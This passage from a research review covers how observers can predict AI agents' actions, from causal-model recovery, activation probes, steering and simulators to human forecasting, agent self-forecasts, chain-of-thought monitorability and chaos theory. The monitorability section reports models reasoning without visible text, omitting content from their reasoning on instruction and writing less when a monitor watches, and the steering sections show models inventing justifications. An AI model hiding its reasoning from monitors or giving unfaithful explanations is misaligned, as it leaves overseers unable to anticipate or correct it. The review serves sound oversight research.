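An observer who can change the environment at will learns much more. Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt with the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$, tells the agent the value of $\alpha$, and observes at what value the agent switches treatments.

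Suppose treatment A works only when the variable is 0 and then cures 30% of patients, while B works only when it is 1. If the agent switches from A to B at $\alpha = 0.25$, its model must rate the two treatments equally at that point. So 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.25 × $q$, where $q$ is the cure rate the agent expects from B when the variable is 1, which gives $q$ = 0.9. By repeating this with many mixtures of interventions, the experimenter can almost always recover the agent's causal model of everything that affects its utility. The experimenter has to know that utility, and the agent has to respond optimally to every intervention. If its responses are only nearly optimal, the experimenter can recover an approximate model.

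This requires an enormous amount of testing. The proof uses unlimited exact queries to the agent's policy, and Levine leaves open how many experiments an observer would need with only sampled actions. Someone with that much control could often test the agent directly in the situation of interest, so the method would be more useful for situations that nobody can stage, such as a disaster.

Varying the goals is another option. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can follow instructions with up to $n$ sub-goals in a fixed environment. They offer it a choice between two incompatible goals, and its action shows which goal it has the better chance of reaching. From many such choices they estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

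$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a true probability of 0.5, an optimal agent with 51 sub-goals reveals it to within 0.1. An agent that is guaranteed only a quarter of the best possible success rate still reveals it to within 0.2. By contrast, an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

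Richens and colleagues tested this in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption behind the bound, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

A model recovered this way can help predict how an agent will pursue a new goal in a familiar environment, but it may not be enough to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. If two quantities always change together, an agent can pursue any goal perfectly well without knowing which one causes the other. The direction of cause and effect matters once an outside intervention fixes one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but *General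 Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

### Do language models act on stable beliefs?

All of this assumes that the agent is consistent enough to have something like beliefs. Richens and colleagues say that current agents do not satisfy the standard axioms of rationality. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) mentions the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, and treats whether models have stable beliefs as largely an empirical question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

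Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine language models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they asked 16 questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen about what to do. They then inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

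This worked well for the most capable models. Predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were much worse for less capable models, partly because those models' choices depended on wording. Someone who maximises expected value should act the same way whether told to act above a probability of one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at 2:1. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even in a subject area and a style of question that the predictor had not been fitted on.

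These results are good evidence for the intentional stance as a practical method, at least for strong models and one-off questions. They do not contradict Bellot and colleagues, because Smolin and Wilder changed the wording and the subject and always had the model's answers to other questions about the same case. An observer of the medical agent who could ask it about patients on the second drug would also have the missing information.

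Bellot and colleagues leave such questions out, because what an agent says it would do may differ from what it does. Smolin and Wilder's new evidence on this is encouraging. For the best models, the answer to one question about probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. But the "decisions" in their experiment were also answers to questions, and nobody acted on them. An agent that books the treatment itself, after a long series of steps, could behave differently.

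Beliefs can also change within a single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Evidence from the same piece of reasoning generally predicted later answers better than evidence from another one. A few questions in the current conversation may therefore predict what a model will do now better than a record of earlier conversations.

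The theorem limits only observers who rely on behaviour in the old environment. An agent's internal states, which Chung and colleagues used to make predictions in Sokoban, might show which of two models it has. Someone who can run the medical agent could give it the record of a patient on the second drug and see which treatment it prescribes.

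## Predicting actions from internal states, simulations and observation

Measuring how much access to an agent's internal states or to a simulator improves forecasts requires giving several predictors the same task and varying only the information they receive. Chung and colleagues did this in Sokoban, and they believe theirs was the first formal comparison of how predictable different types of learned agents are.

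### Four agents in Sokoban

Each puzzle had four boxes and four marked squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, and it pays to plan ahead. Chung and colleagues trained four types of agent on 25 million moves each:

- MuZero learns a model of the game and searches through possible continuations in that model before every move.
- Thinker also learns a model, but it learns how to search as well, where MuZero follows a search procedure that people wrote.
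- DRC has neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. It is a network that repeats its calculation several times before each move, and it plays better with more repetitions, which some researchers take as a sign that it has learned to plan.
- IMPALA is a network that reacts to the current board. Agents of this type show no sign of planning and usually do badly in games that require it.

All four agents chose actions greedily and Sokoban is deterministic, so randomness explains few if any of the errors in the main experiment. Most errors occurred because the predictor had too little information or had learned too little from it.

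The predictor was another neural network. It predicted the agent's next five moves and, separately, whether the agent would stand on the blue square within five moves. Chung and colleagues trained it on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested it on 10,000 others. One version received only the current board and the move the agent had just chosen, while another also received part of the agent's internal state.

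For MuZero, this extra information was the line of play that its search had visited most often. With this plan, the predictor got all five moves right 87% of the time, compared with 40% without it. If errors are independent, per-move accuracy rose from 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement. MuZero can depart from its plan because it searches again after every move, and the new search may favour a different line.

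The internal states of DRC and IMPALA are activations, the numbers that a network's hidden layers produce. Using them improved the five-move forecasts only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain a plan that is hard to read, or may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the second probably accounts for at least part of the gain, because the forecasts also improved for IMPALA, which doesn't seem to plan at all.

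The jump from 40% to 87% is therefore better evidence about MuZero than about internal states in general. MuZero's plan is a list of moves and boards, and its first five moves are already a forecast, so a predictor needs to learn little more than when that forecast is reliable. Most learned agents, including language models, are closer to DRC in this respect.

In event forecasting, however, the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help to predict whether the agent would stand on the blue square. The square did not affect the reward, so training gave these agents no incentive to track it. The forecasts improved slightly when the predictor also received activations from IMPALA's earlier layers, which contain more detail about the board. MuZero and Thinker did not have this problem, because Chung and colleagues had trained the two agents' models of the game to reproduce the whole board, including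 the blue square.

This result is a problem for predicting accidents from an agent's internal states. If the designers forgot to penalise some kind of damage, the agent may not represent that damage at all, in which case a predictor has no representation of it to read.

### Running the agent in an imperfect simulator

Chung and colleagues also tried simulation for DRC and IMPALA. They trained a network to predict the next board from the current board and the agent's move, ran the agent in this simulated game for five moves, and gave the result to the predictor. One run was enough because neither the agent nor the simulator made random choices.

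These forecasts were better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans, for both moves and events. The simulator was so close to the real game that the agents behaved almost identically in both.

Few simulators outside board games are that good, so Chung and colleagues made theirs inaccurate in three ways. First, they used a much smaller network. In one example, it let the player push a box through a wall, and the blue square disappeared. Second, they replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with no move. The simulator could not represent chance, and the player gradually faded from its predicted boards. Third, they displayed the player up to one square away from its true position. The player vanished completely from the predicted boards, and all four agents played badly.

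Errors in the predicted boards generally harmed forecasts of moves less when the forecasts relied on plans than when they relied on simulated runs. A plan can be useful even if its predicted boards are wrong, because MuZero's search depends mainly on good estimates of the reward and of how promising a position is. A simulated run feeds the predicted boards back to the agent. If they are wrong, the agent may face situations that never occurred in its training, where its reaction is a poor guide to what it will do in the real game.

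Neither plans nor simulation was consistently better for predicting events. Chung and colleagues suspect that the inaccurate models often got the event itself wrong, in which case knowing the moves doesn't help.

These results come from one game and a forecast of five moves, and the tests with inaccurate simulators used only one trained agent of each type. It is still plausible that simulation works best when the simulator is accurate, and that a readable plan is the safer source when it isn't. Chung and colleagues add that simulation may not suit self-driving cars, because camera images are difficult to predict. For the complaints agent described earlier, the simulator would have to imitate customers.

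### Reading a choice before the model reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called the chain of thought, can be hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Language models have no search tree for an observer to inspect, but if a probe can read the coming choice from activations at the start, the observer learns of it before the model writes any reasoning.

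Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on the decision to call a tool. They used two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test questions. One set, When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice examples, each with a user's request and a list of available tools. Calling a tool is the right decision in 57% of them. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for more information or say that it can't help.

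Their probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it would score a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. Before the first token of reasoning, it was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

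The probes' score then dropped noticeably about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and returned almost to 1 by the end. The decision they read at the start matched the one they read at the end in more than 80% of cases. So the early reading is a good forecast, but in up to a fifth of cases something in the reasoning seems to change the decision.

The results are similar for yes-or-no questions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four tasks. The models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history, decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises, judge whether social behaviour was acceptable, and say whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Each probe was trained on 500 questions and tested on another 500. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models.

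| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUROC of probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |
| Social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |

The probe did worst on logic, where reasoning helped the model most. For the other four models the logic score was even lower, between 0.69 and 0.78. This makes sense because a model that can answer a question immediately already has the answer in its activations before it starts to write, while there is much less to read in advance if it has to work the answer out in writing.

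### Is the probe better than simpler forecasts?

A high score is impressive only if simpler methods do worse. One simple method is to predict that the model will answer correctly. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model in the same experiment, answered 77% of the anachronism questions correctly with reasoning, so someone who knew every correct answer would predict the model's answer about 77% of the time. The probe's AUROC there was 0.997, higher than any such method could reach, so the probe must have predicted many of the model's mistakes.

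Another method is to predict the action from the text of the prompt. This could work well for tool calls, since a model with no suitable tool in its list will rarely call one, and an ordinary text classifier might detect that. We therefore can't tell from a probe's AUROC of 0.95 how much the activations improve on a prediction made from the prompt alone.

Mendi and Bent (2026) made this comparison in *Why2Speak* and found a case where the activations add very little. They had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at each point whether to speak. Until the reasoning ended, their probes scored 0.64 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a predictor that used only the text scored 0.631. The probe scored 0.976 once the reasoning had ended, but the written reasoning may already state the decision by then, and Mendi and Bent warn that a probe can pick this up from the text.

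They also warn that the data are unbalanced. The assistant should speak at only about 13% of the points, so a predictor that always predicts silence would be right about 87% of the time without having learned anything.

A third simple method is to predict what a model will do with reasoning by running it without reasoning. Qwen3-8B can run in both modes, but its behavior here differed so much between them that the method would have failed badly. Turning reasoning on reduced how often the model spoke when it should have stayed silent from 99% to 23%, but increased how often it stayed silent when it should have spoken from 3% to 58%.

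It is unclear why a probe can read tool calls early but decisions to speak only late. Perhaps the models can usually compute immediately whether a tool fits a request, whereas the value of a remark depends on several things that the model has to process in writing. The results for logic would fit this explanation.

Transfer to unfamiliar situations is another open problem. Cox and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and task and tested it on further questions from the same task. Esakkiraja and colleagues also report scores on held-out examples of the kind they trained on. The observer of the medical agent needs a forecast for patients on a second drug, and a probe trained only on ordinary patients might rely on a regularity that the drug removes.

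### Changing the signal to see whether the choice changes

A probe can predict a model's choice accurately without reading anything that affects it. For example, if prompts about weather usually lead to tool calls, a probe could predict tool calls by detecting in the activations that the prompt mentions weather, even if the model doesn't use that information to choose. The probe would fail when weather prompts stopped leading to tool calls. A probe that reads something the model uses to choose is more likely to work in new situations, so it's worth testing whether a probe does this.

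The usual test is steering, in which researchers change the activations during a run and see whether the decision changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before reasoning in cases with a tool call, $\mu_+$, and in cases without one, $\mu_-$. Then they added a multiple of the difference to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. When the models reasoned before deciding, steering at the strongest settings reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction. An equally strong push in an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, reversed no decisions.

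This is good evidence that the signal affects the choice, but weaker evidence that the signal determines it. A push with $\alpha = 1$ would be enough to move the average case without a tool call to the average case with one. The smallest value Esakkiraja and colleagues tried was 4, and in the six combinations where they used it on reasoning models, it reversed at most 16% of decisions. Something else in the network must usually keep the decision from changing.

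Cox and colleagues ran a similar test, but for each question they also pushed the activations equally hard in a random direction. This comparison is stricter because a strong enough push in any direction can make a model answer at random, and random answers to yes-or-no questions differ from the original half of the time. Random pushes changed many answers, but pushes in the direction found by the probe changed more for every model and task. The difference was largest in the two largest models, where random pushes changed fewer answers. In a reasoning model tested separately, neither kind of push changed many answers.

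They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so most answers did not depend on the text. But when they replaced it with mistaken reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer to more than half of the anachronism questions, the same questions on which the early probe was almost perfect.

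An early reading thus predicts what the model will answer if its reasoning proceeds as usual. If something unusual enters the text before the model answers, such as a misleading web page or a false claim by the customer, the prediction can fail even though the probe read the activations correctly.

### What an explanation lets a reader predict

A model's own explanation may be the easiest source of forecasts, because people can read it without access to the weights, but it can mislead them. Researchers call a model simulatable if people or other models can predict its answers, and they can test an explanation by checking whether it helps predict the model's answers to altered versions of a question. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is too low. A reader will expect it to approve the same application with a higher income. If the model actually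 reacted to the postcode, it will reject the altered application too, and the reader's prediction will be wrong.

A fair test has to include readers who see only the original question and answer. The answers to many altered questions are easy to predict without the explanation, so only the improvement over these readers' predictions counts in its favour.

The improvement is probably not always large, or even positive. Mendi and Bent cite earlier experiments in which models followed a biasing cue in the prompt without mentioning it in their explanations. A reader who trusted such an explanation would expect the model to give the same answer without the cue, and would often be wrong.

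Steering a model towards an action can lead it to invent reasons for that action. When a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume, the model normally explains that it can't play songs. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered it towards a tool call, it set the volume to 100 and reasoned that this might be what the user wanted. Two other language models classified steered tool calls on When2Call. They agreed on 58 calls, and 53 of those came with invented facts, settings or user wishes to support them.

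In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The steering caused this mistake, but a reader who took the statement at face value would expect the model to repeat it when answering other questions about Messi. Cox and colleagues also found explanations in which the premises were true but the model's answer did not follow from them. A reader who reasoned from those premises would mispredict the model's answer to the original question.

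Nobody steers the complaints agent in this way. These experiments show that a model can write a fluent justification for a choice that has a different cause, and that a reader can't reliably tell from the text. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. There is also some evidence that explanations can help with prediction. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which more explainable models were easier to predict, although it criticizes this literature for having no shared standard for how predictable a model needs to be. The paper also points out that explanations are not strictly necessary, because a system's past accuracy can support a forecast on its own.

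### How well do people predict machines?

The people who supervise AI systems mostly watch the system and decide whether to step in, without seeing activations or explanations. Kandul and colleagues used a simple video game to test how well people do this, in which a player fires the engines of a spaceship to land it between two flags.

Kandul and colleagues recruited 119 students, who first played 30 rounds themselves and landed successfully 10.5% of the time on average. The students then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by a trained neural network and 20 by a practised human. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75% of the flight, and students earned money for correctly guessing whether the landing would succeed. The researchers picked the recordings so that the network and the human succeeded equally often.

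| | Network's landings | Human's landings |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, pilot not known | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, pilot not known | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The numbers are the shares of correct guesses. Students were clearly worse at predicting the network than the human, and knowing which one was flying made little difference. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to flying style. The human usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then descended. The network tended to come down outside the flags and slide the ship sideways along the ground, which may have looked like a failure to students who would never have flown that way themselves.

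Sixty percent of the landings succeeded, so always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time. The students watched at least half of each flight, yet did slightly worse than this when the network was flying. Weighted by the number of successes and failures, their accuracy was about 59% when they knew which pilot was flying and 58% when they didn't. For the human pilot it was 68% and 66%, so watching did help there.

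The students didn't notice the difference. When asked how many landings they had guessed correctly, they gave about the same number for both pilots. Students who had landed more often themselves predicted no better than the others but thought they did. Their estimate of their own accuracy rose by about two percentage points for every ten-point increase in their landing success rate. Being an expert in a task may therefore not make someone a good supervisor of a machine that does the task differently.

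The experiment was limited because the students forecast success rather than particular actions, and nobody told them whether their guesses were right, so they couldn't learn what a good landing by the network looks like. A supervisor with months of experience might do much better. Human skill at predicting machines probably also depends a lot on the task. Kandul and colleagues mention research in which people predicted image classifiers well but did much worse with agents in real-time strategy games.

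### Agents that forecast their own success

One might expect an agent to be the best forecaster of its own behaviour, since it has access to itself, and some evidence from simple cases supports this. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models gave probabilities that agreed well with their other answers about the same case. Kadavath and colleagues showed earlier that language models can predict which factual questions they will answer correctly.

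The results are different for long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models at the start of 2026. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where agents must repair or extend real software, changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second agent built on the same model then examined the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

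| Model | Average forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An outside observer with a record of past results would have done far better than this. Predicting a 77% chance of success for the Gemini agent on every task would give a Brier score of 0.47, while always predicting 22% would give 0.17. Even always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

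The forecasts were also bad at telling successful solutions from failed ones, which can't be fixed by subtracting the usual overconfidence. A successful solution received a higher forecast than a failed one 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Forecasts made before the work began, when the agent could read the code but not change or run it, were slightly better at this for all three models, at 62%, 64% and 53%. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the forecaster more confident and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. Gemini's early forecasts averaged 99%, so they could vary little from task to task.

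Forecasts made partway through the work didn't help distinguish successes from failures either. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, but the drop was almost the same on tasks that later succeeded as on tasks that later failed. An operator who stopped every run at the first sign of doubt would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

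Kaddour and colleagues got better results when they told the second agent to search for bugs before giving a forecast. In one task, an ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new information from the output, and gave it 25%. The change failed. Across all models, the share of failed solutions that received a forecast of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

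For GPT, however, the instruction only lowered all forecasts by about the same amount, and a standard statistical correction of the original forecasts produced much better calibration. For the other two models, forecasts fell more for failed solutions than for successful ones, as they should, though the evidence is again weak. The statistical correction needs a record of which solutions worked, which is the kind of data an outside observer collects.

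Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right.

These results are about success, but an agent could know exactly what it will do without knowing whether it will work. Testing whether a model has special knowledge of its own choices would require comparing its forecasts with those of another model that has the same information, including a record of how the first model usually behaves. Kaddour and colleagues made a related comparison by having models judge other models' solutions. GPT rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than those of other models, while Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. All the models were overconfident, whichever model had produced the solution. These findings don't suggest that a model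 understands its own work better than it understands other models' work.

### Forecasts from visible reasoning

For several years, reading a model's reasoning has been the most practical way to predict its actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that people should monitor this reasoning for signs that a system intends to misbehave. They acknowledged that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, and warned that developers' choices could remove the opportunity to do it.

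Reading a model's written reasoning works best when the model cannot do the task without writing things down. On the logic questions, an observer could learn little from the early activations, but the reasoning that followed contained much of the work. A hard task may therefore force a model to leave evidence of what it is doing. The more a model can do without writing, the harder the task has to be.

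That limit has moved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked it in tests of new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures for mathematics. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student good at competition mathematics about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

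OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies a likely cause. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and some changes to network design also improve this ability. Because developers want better models for other reasons, OpenAI expects reading the written reasoning to become less reliable as models improve.

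The reasoning that models write down may also become less informative. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models given this instruction and gives no figures for ordinary use. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching. Observers who rely on written reasoning therefore have to consider that monitoring may change it.

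Visible reasoning is useful for now. AISI expects monitoring to work best when unusual behaviour is difficult to hide or takes a long chain of reasoning to carry out, and a task that takes a person several days is far longer than 40 minutes. But a current model can easily make a short decision, such as whether to refund a customer, without writing out any reasoning.

Probes might make up for some of the loss. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, early activations were most informative on the tasks where the models least needed to write out their reasoning. If models move more of their reasoning out of the text, more of it may become readable in their internal states. This is only a guess, because all the models in these probing experiments were small and open, and nobody knows whether a simple probe would work as well on 40 minutes of unwritten mathematics. Probes would also help only people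 with access to the weights, which for the strongest models usually means the company that made them.

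## Chaos and the argument from sensitivity

An observer with an agent's weights, its internal states and a good simulator can still lose track of the agent, because tiny errors in the starting point grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran into this problem when he repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from an earlier printout. The new run matched the old one at first but then drifted away from it, because the printout had rounded the numbers. Lorenz had entered 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*. Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* quotes his recollection that the differences doubled about every four days, until the two runs no longer resembled each other some time in the second month.

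This timing is about as expected. The rounding error was roughly 1/4,000 of the number, and twelve doublings, which take 48 days at four days each, multiply an error by 4,096.

Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) showed that the problem extends beyond one program. If a system stays within bounds and never repeats itself, small changes to its state usually lead to considerably different futures. Researchers began to call this chaos in the 1970s.

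### What counts as chaos

Chaos is bounded, non-repeating behaviour of a deterministic system in which tiny differences grow exponentially on average. A system is deterministic if each state leads to only one future. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures the growth. If two states start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is roughly $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, so nearby states separate when $\lambda$ is positive and converge when it is negative. The exact definition takes the limit of a very small initial distance and a very long time:

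$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty}\; \lim_{\delta_0 \to 0}\; \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}.$$

A positive exponent is not enough for chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of multiplying a number by 1.1 at every step. Differences grow exponentially, but the number just grows towards infinity, which is easy to forecast. A positive exponent does not guarantee chaos even when the system stays within bounds. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) describe a system that, in its simplest version, doubles a number between −1 and 1 until it reaches either limit, where it stays. The exponent at zero is positive, yet every positive number ends at 1 and every negative number at −1.

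Chaos also differs from randomness. A chaotic system restarted from exactly the same state does exactly the same thing again, while a fair die may not. Chaos does not require complexity, since a rule with one variable can be chaotic. A building with millions of parts can stand still for a century, so complexity does not guarantee chaos either.

In a chaotic system, each improvement in an observer's information extends the forecast only a little. Ordinary ignorance is easier to fix. For example, an observer who doesn't know whether the shop's database will return "delivered" or "lost" can remove that uncertainty by looking it up.

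Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on a single definition of chaos, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists counterexamples to all the common ones. The Lyapunov exponent is defined mathematically in the limit of infinite time and infinitesimal errors. Real systems run for a limited time and have larger errors, so a measured exponent is always an estimate.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

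Suppose an observer knows the starting state to within an error $\delta$ and can tolerate an error of $\varepsilon$ in the forecast. The forecast fails when the first has grown into the second, so that $\delta e^{\lambda t} = \varepsilon$. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

The logarithm is the bad news for forecasters, because multiplying the precision of a measurement only adds to the horizon. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, work this out for the logistic map, which replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$ at every step. If we write $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$, the next value is

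$$4\sin^2\theta\,(1-\sin^2\theta) = \sin^2(2\theta).$$

Each step doubles the angle, and therefore doubles any error in the angle. The exponent is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

An observer who knows $x$ to within $10^{-10}$ and can tolerate an error of 0.1 has a horizon of $\ln(10^9)/\ln 2$, or about 30 steps. Measuring $x$ a thousand times more precisely adds only $\ln(1000)/\ln 2$, or about 10 steps. The table shows what happens with a much larger initial difference, using starting points of 0.300 and 0.301.

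| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.0632 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.2714 |

The gap reaches 0.1 at step 7, close to the 6.6 steps the formula predicts. But it grows unevenly, and even shrinks between steps 2 and 3, because the map brings numbers near 0.5 closer together. Some starting points therefore allow longer forecasts than others. The review *Predictability* gives figures for the three-equation model from Lorenz's 1963 paper. At one setting, the horizon averages 10.8 time units with a standard deviation of 1.8. At another, it averages 8.2 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the average there is a poor guide to any particular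 forecast.

Because the angle doubles at each step, the value after $n$ steps is $x_n = \sin^2(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0})$. Using this formula to skip the intermediate steps doesn't extend the prediction horizon, because the computer must round the angle and the factor $2^n$ magnifies the rounding error as fast as the repeated steps would. Angelidis and colleagues prove that the horizon is still about 3.3 steps per decimal digit of precision.

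They also describe the tent map, a close relative of the logistic map that only doubles numbers and subtracts them from 2. A computer can do this exactly with fractions, so someone who starts from an exactly known fraction can compute the path for as long as they like without errors growing. The horizon therefore comes from rounding and errors in the starting point, not from the rule itself.

*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) calls forecasts effectively meaningless beyond a time of $1/\lambda$. This common rule of thumb ignores the size of the starting error. For the logistic map, $1/\lambda$ is 1.4 steps, but an observer who knows the starting value to ten correct digits can forecast 30 steps. The rule is reasonable only when measurements are very poor.

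### Musiolik's argument

Grzegorz Musiolik of the German Aerospace Center applies these ideas to AI. The argument of Musiolik's *Predictability of AI Decisions* runs roughly as follows:

1. Systems with very simple mathematical rules can be unpredictable, because a slight change in the starting conditions changes what they do.
2. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with rewards, can be unpredictable in the same way, especially in complex tasks with many inputs.
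3. Nobody can therefore predict some of these agents' decisions.
4. People should instead build statistical models of the outcomes that may follow a decision and of their risks.

Musiolik adds that an observer could not distinguish this unpredictability from free will, and asks whether people can control such agents.

The logistic map shows that a simple system can be unpredictable, in the sense that it can't be predicted beyond some horizon. Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting, for example, that it rains in 30% of the runs. Because such forecasts are useful, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the unpredictability of chaotic systems a myth. That seems a little strong, since nobody can forecast the weather on a given afternoon next year, but it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes prediction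 impossible.

The horizon formula does not include the forecaster's ability, so the limit chaos places on prediction differs from the limit on a weak chess player predicting a strong one. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that some predictions would be unreliable even for an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster. A more intelligent forecaster could build better instruments, but each extra digit of precision would extend the forecast by only a few steps.

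Musiolik's argument is weakest where it moves from physics to learned agents by analogy. An analogy cannot show that any particular agent has a positive Lyapunov exponent, and neither can the fact that the agent has many inputs. For example, a policy that averages a thousand sensor readings reacts less to an error in one of them than a policy that relies on a single sensor.

### One choice and a long run

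A single decision cannot be chaotic in the technical sense. The Lyapunov exponent describes how small differences grow over a long run, whereas a network that chooses one action performs a fixed calculation and stops. A small change in the input can still change the action, but only if the input is close to a boundary at which the agent switches actions.

Away from such boundaries, small differences don't change a discrete choice. Suppose an agent goes left when the logistic map's value is below 0.5 and right otherwise. The two runs in the table give the same choice at every step from 0 to 7, even though the gap between them grows a hundredfold. The choices first differ at step 8.

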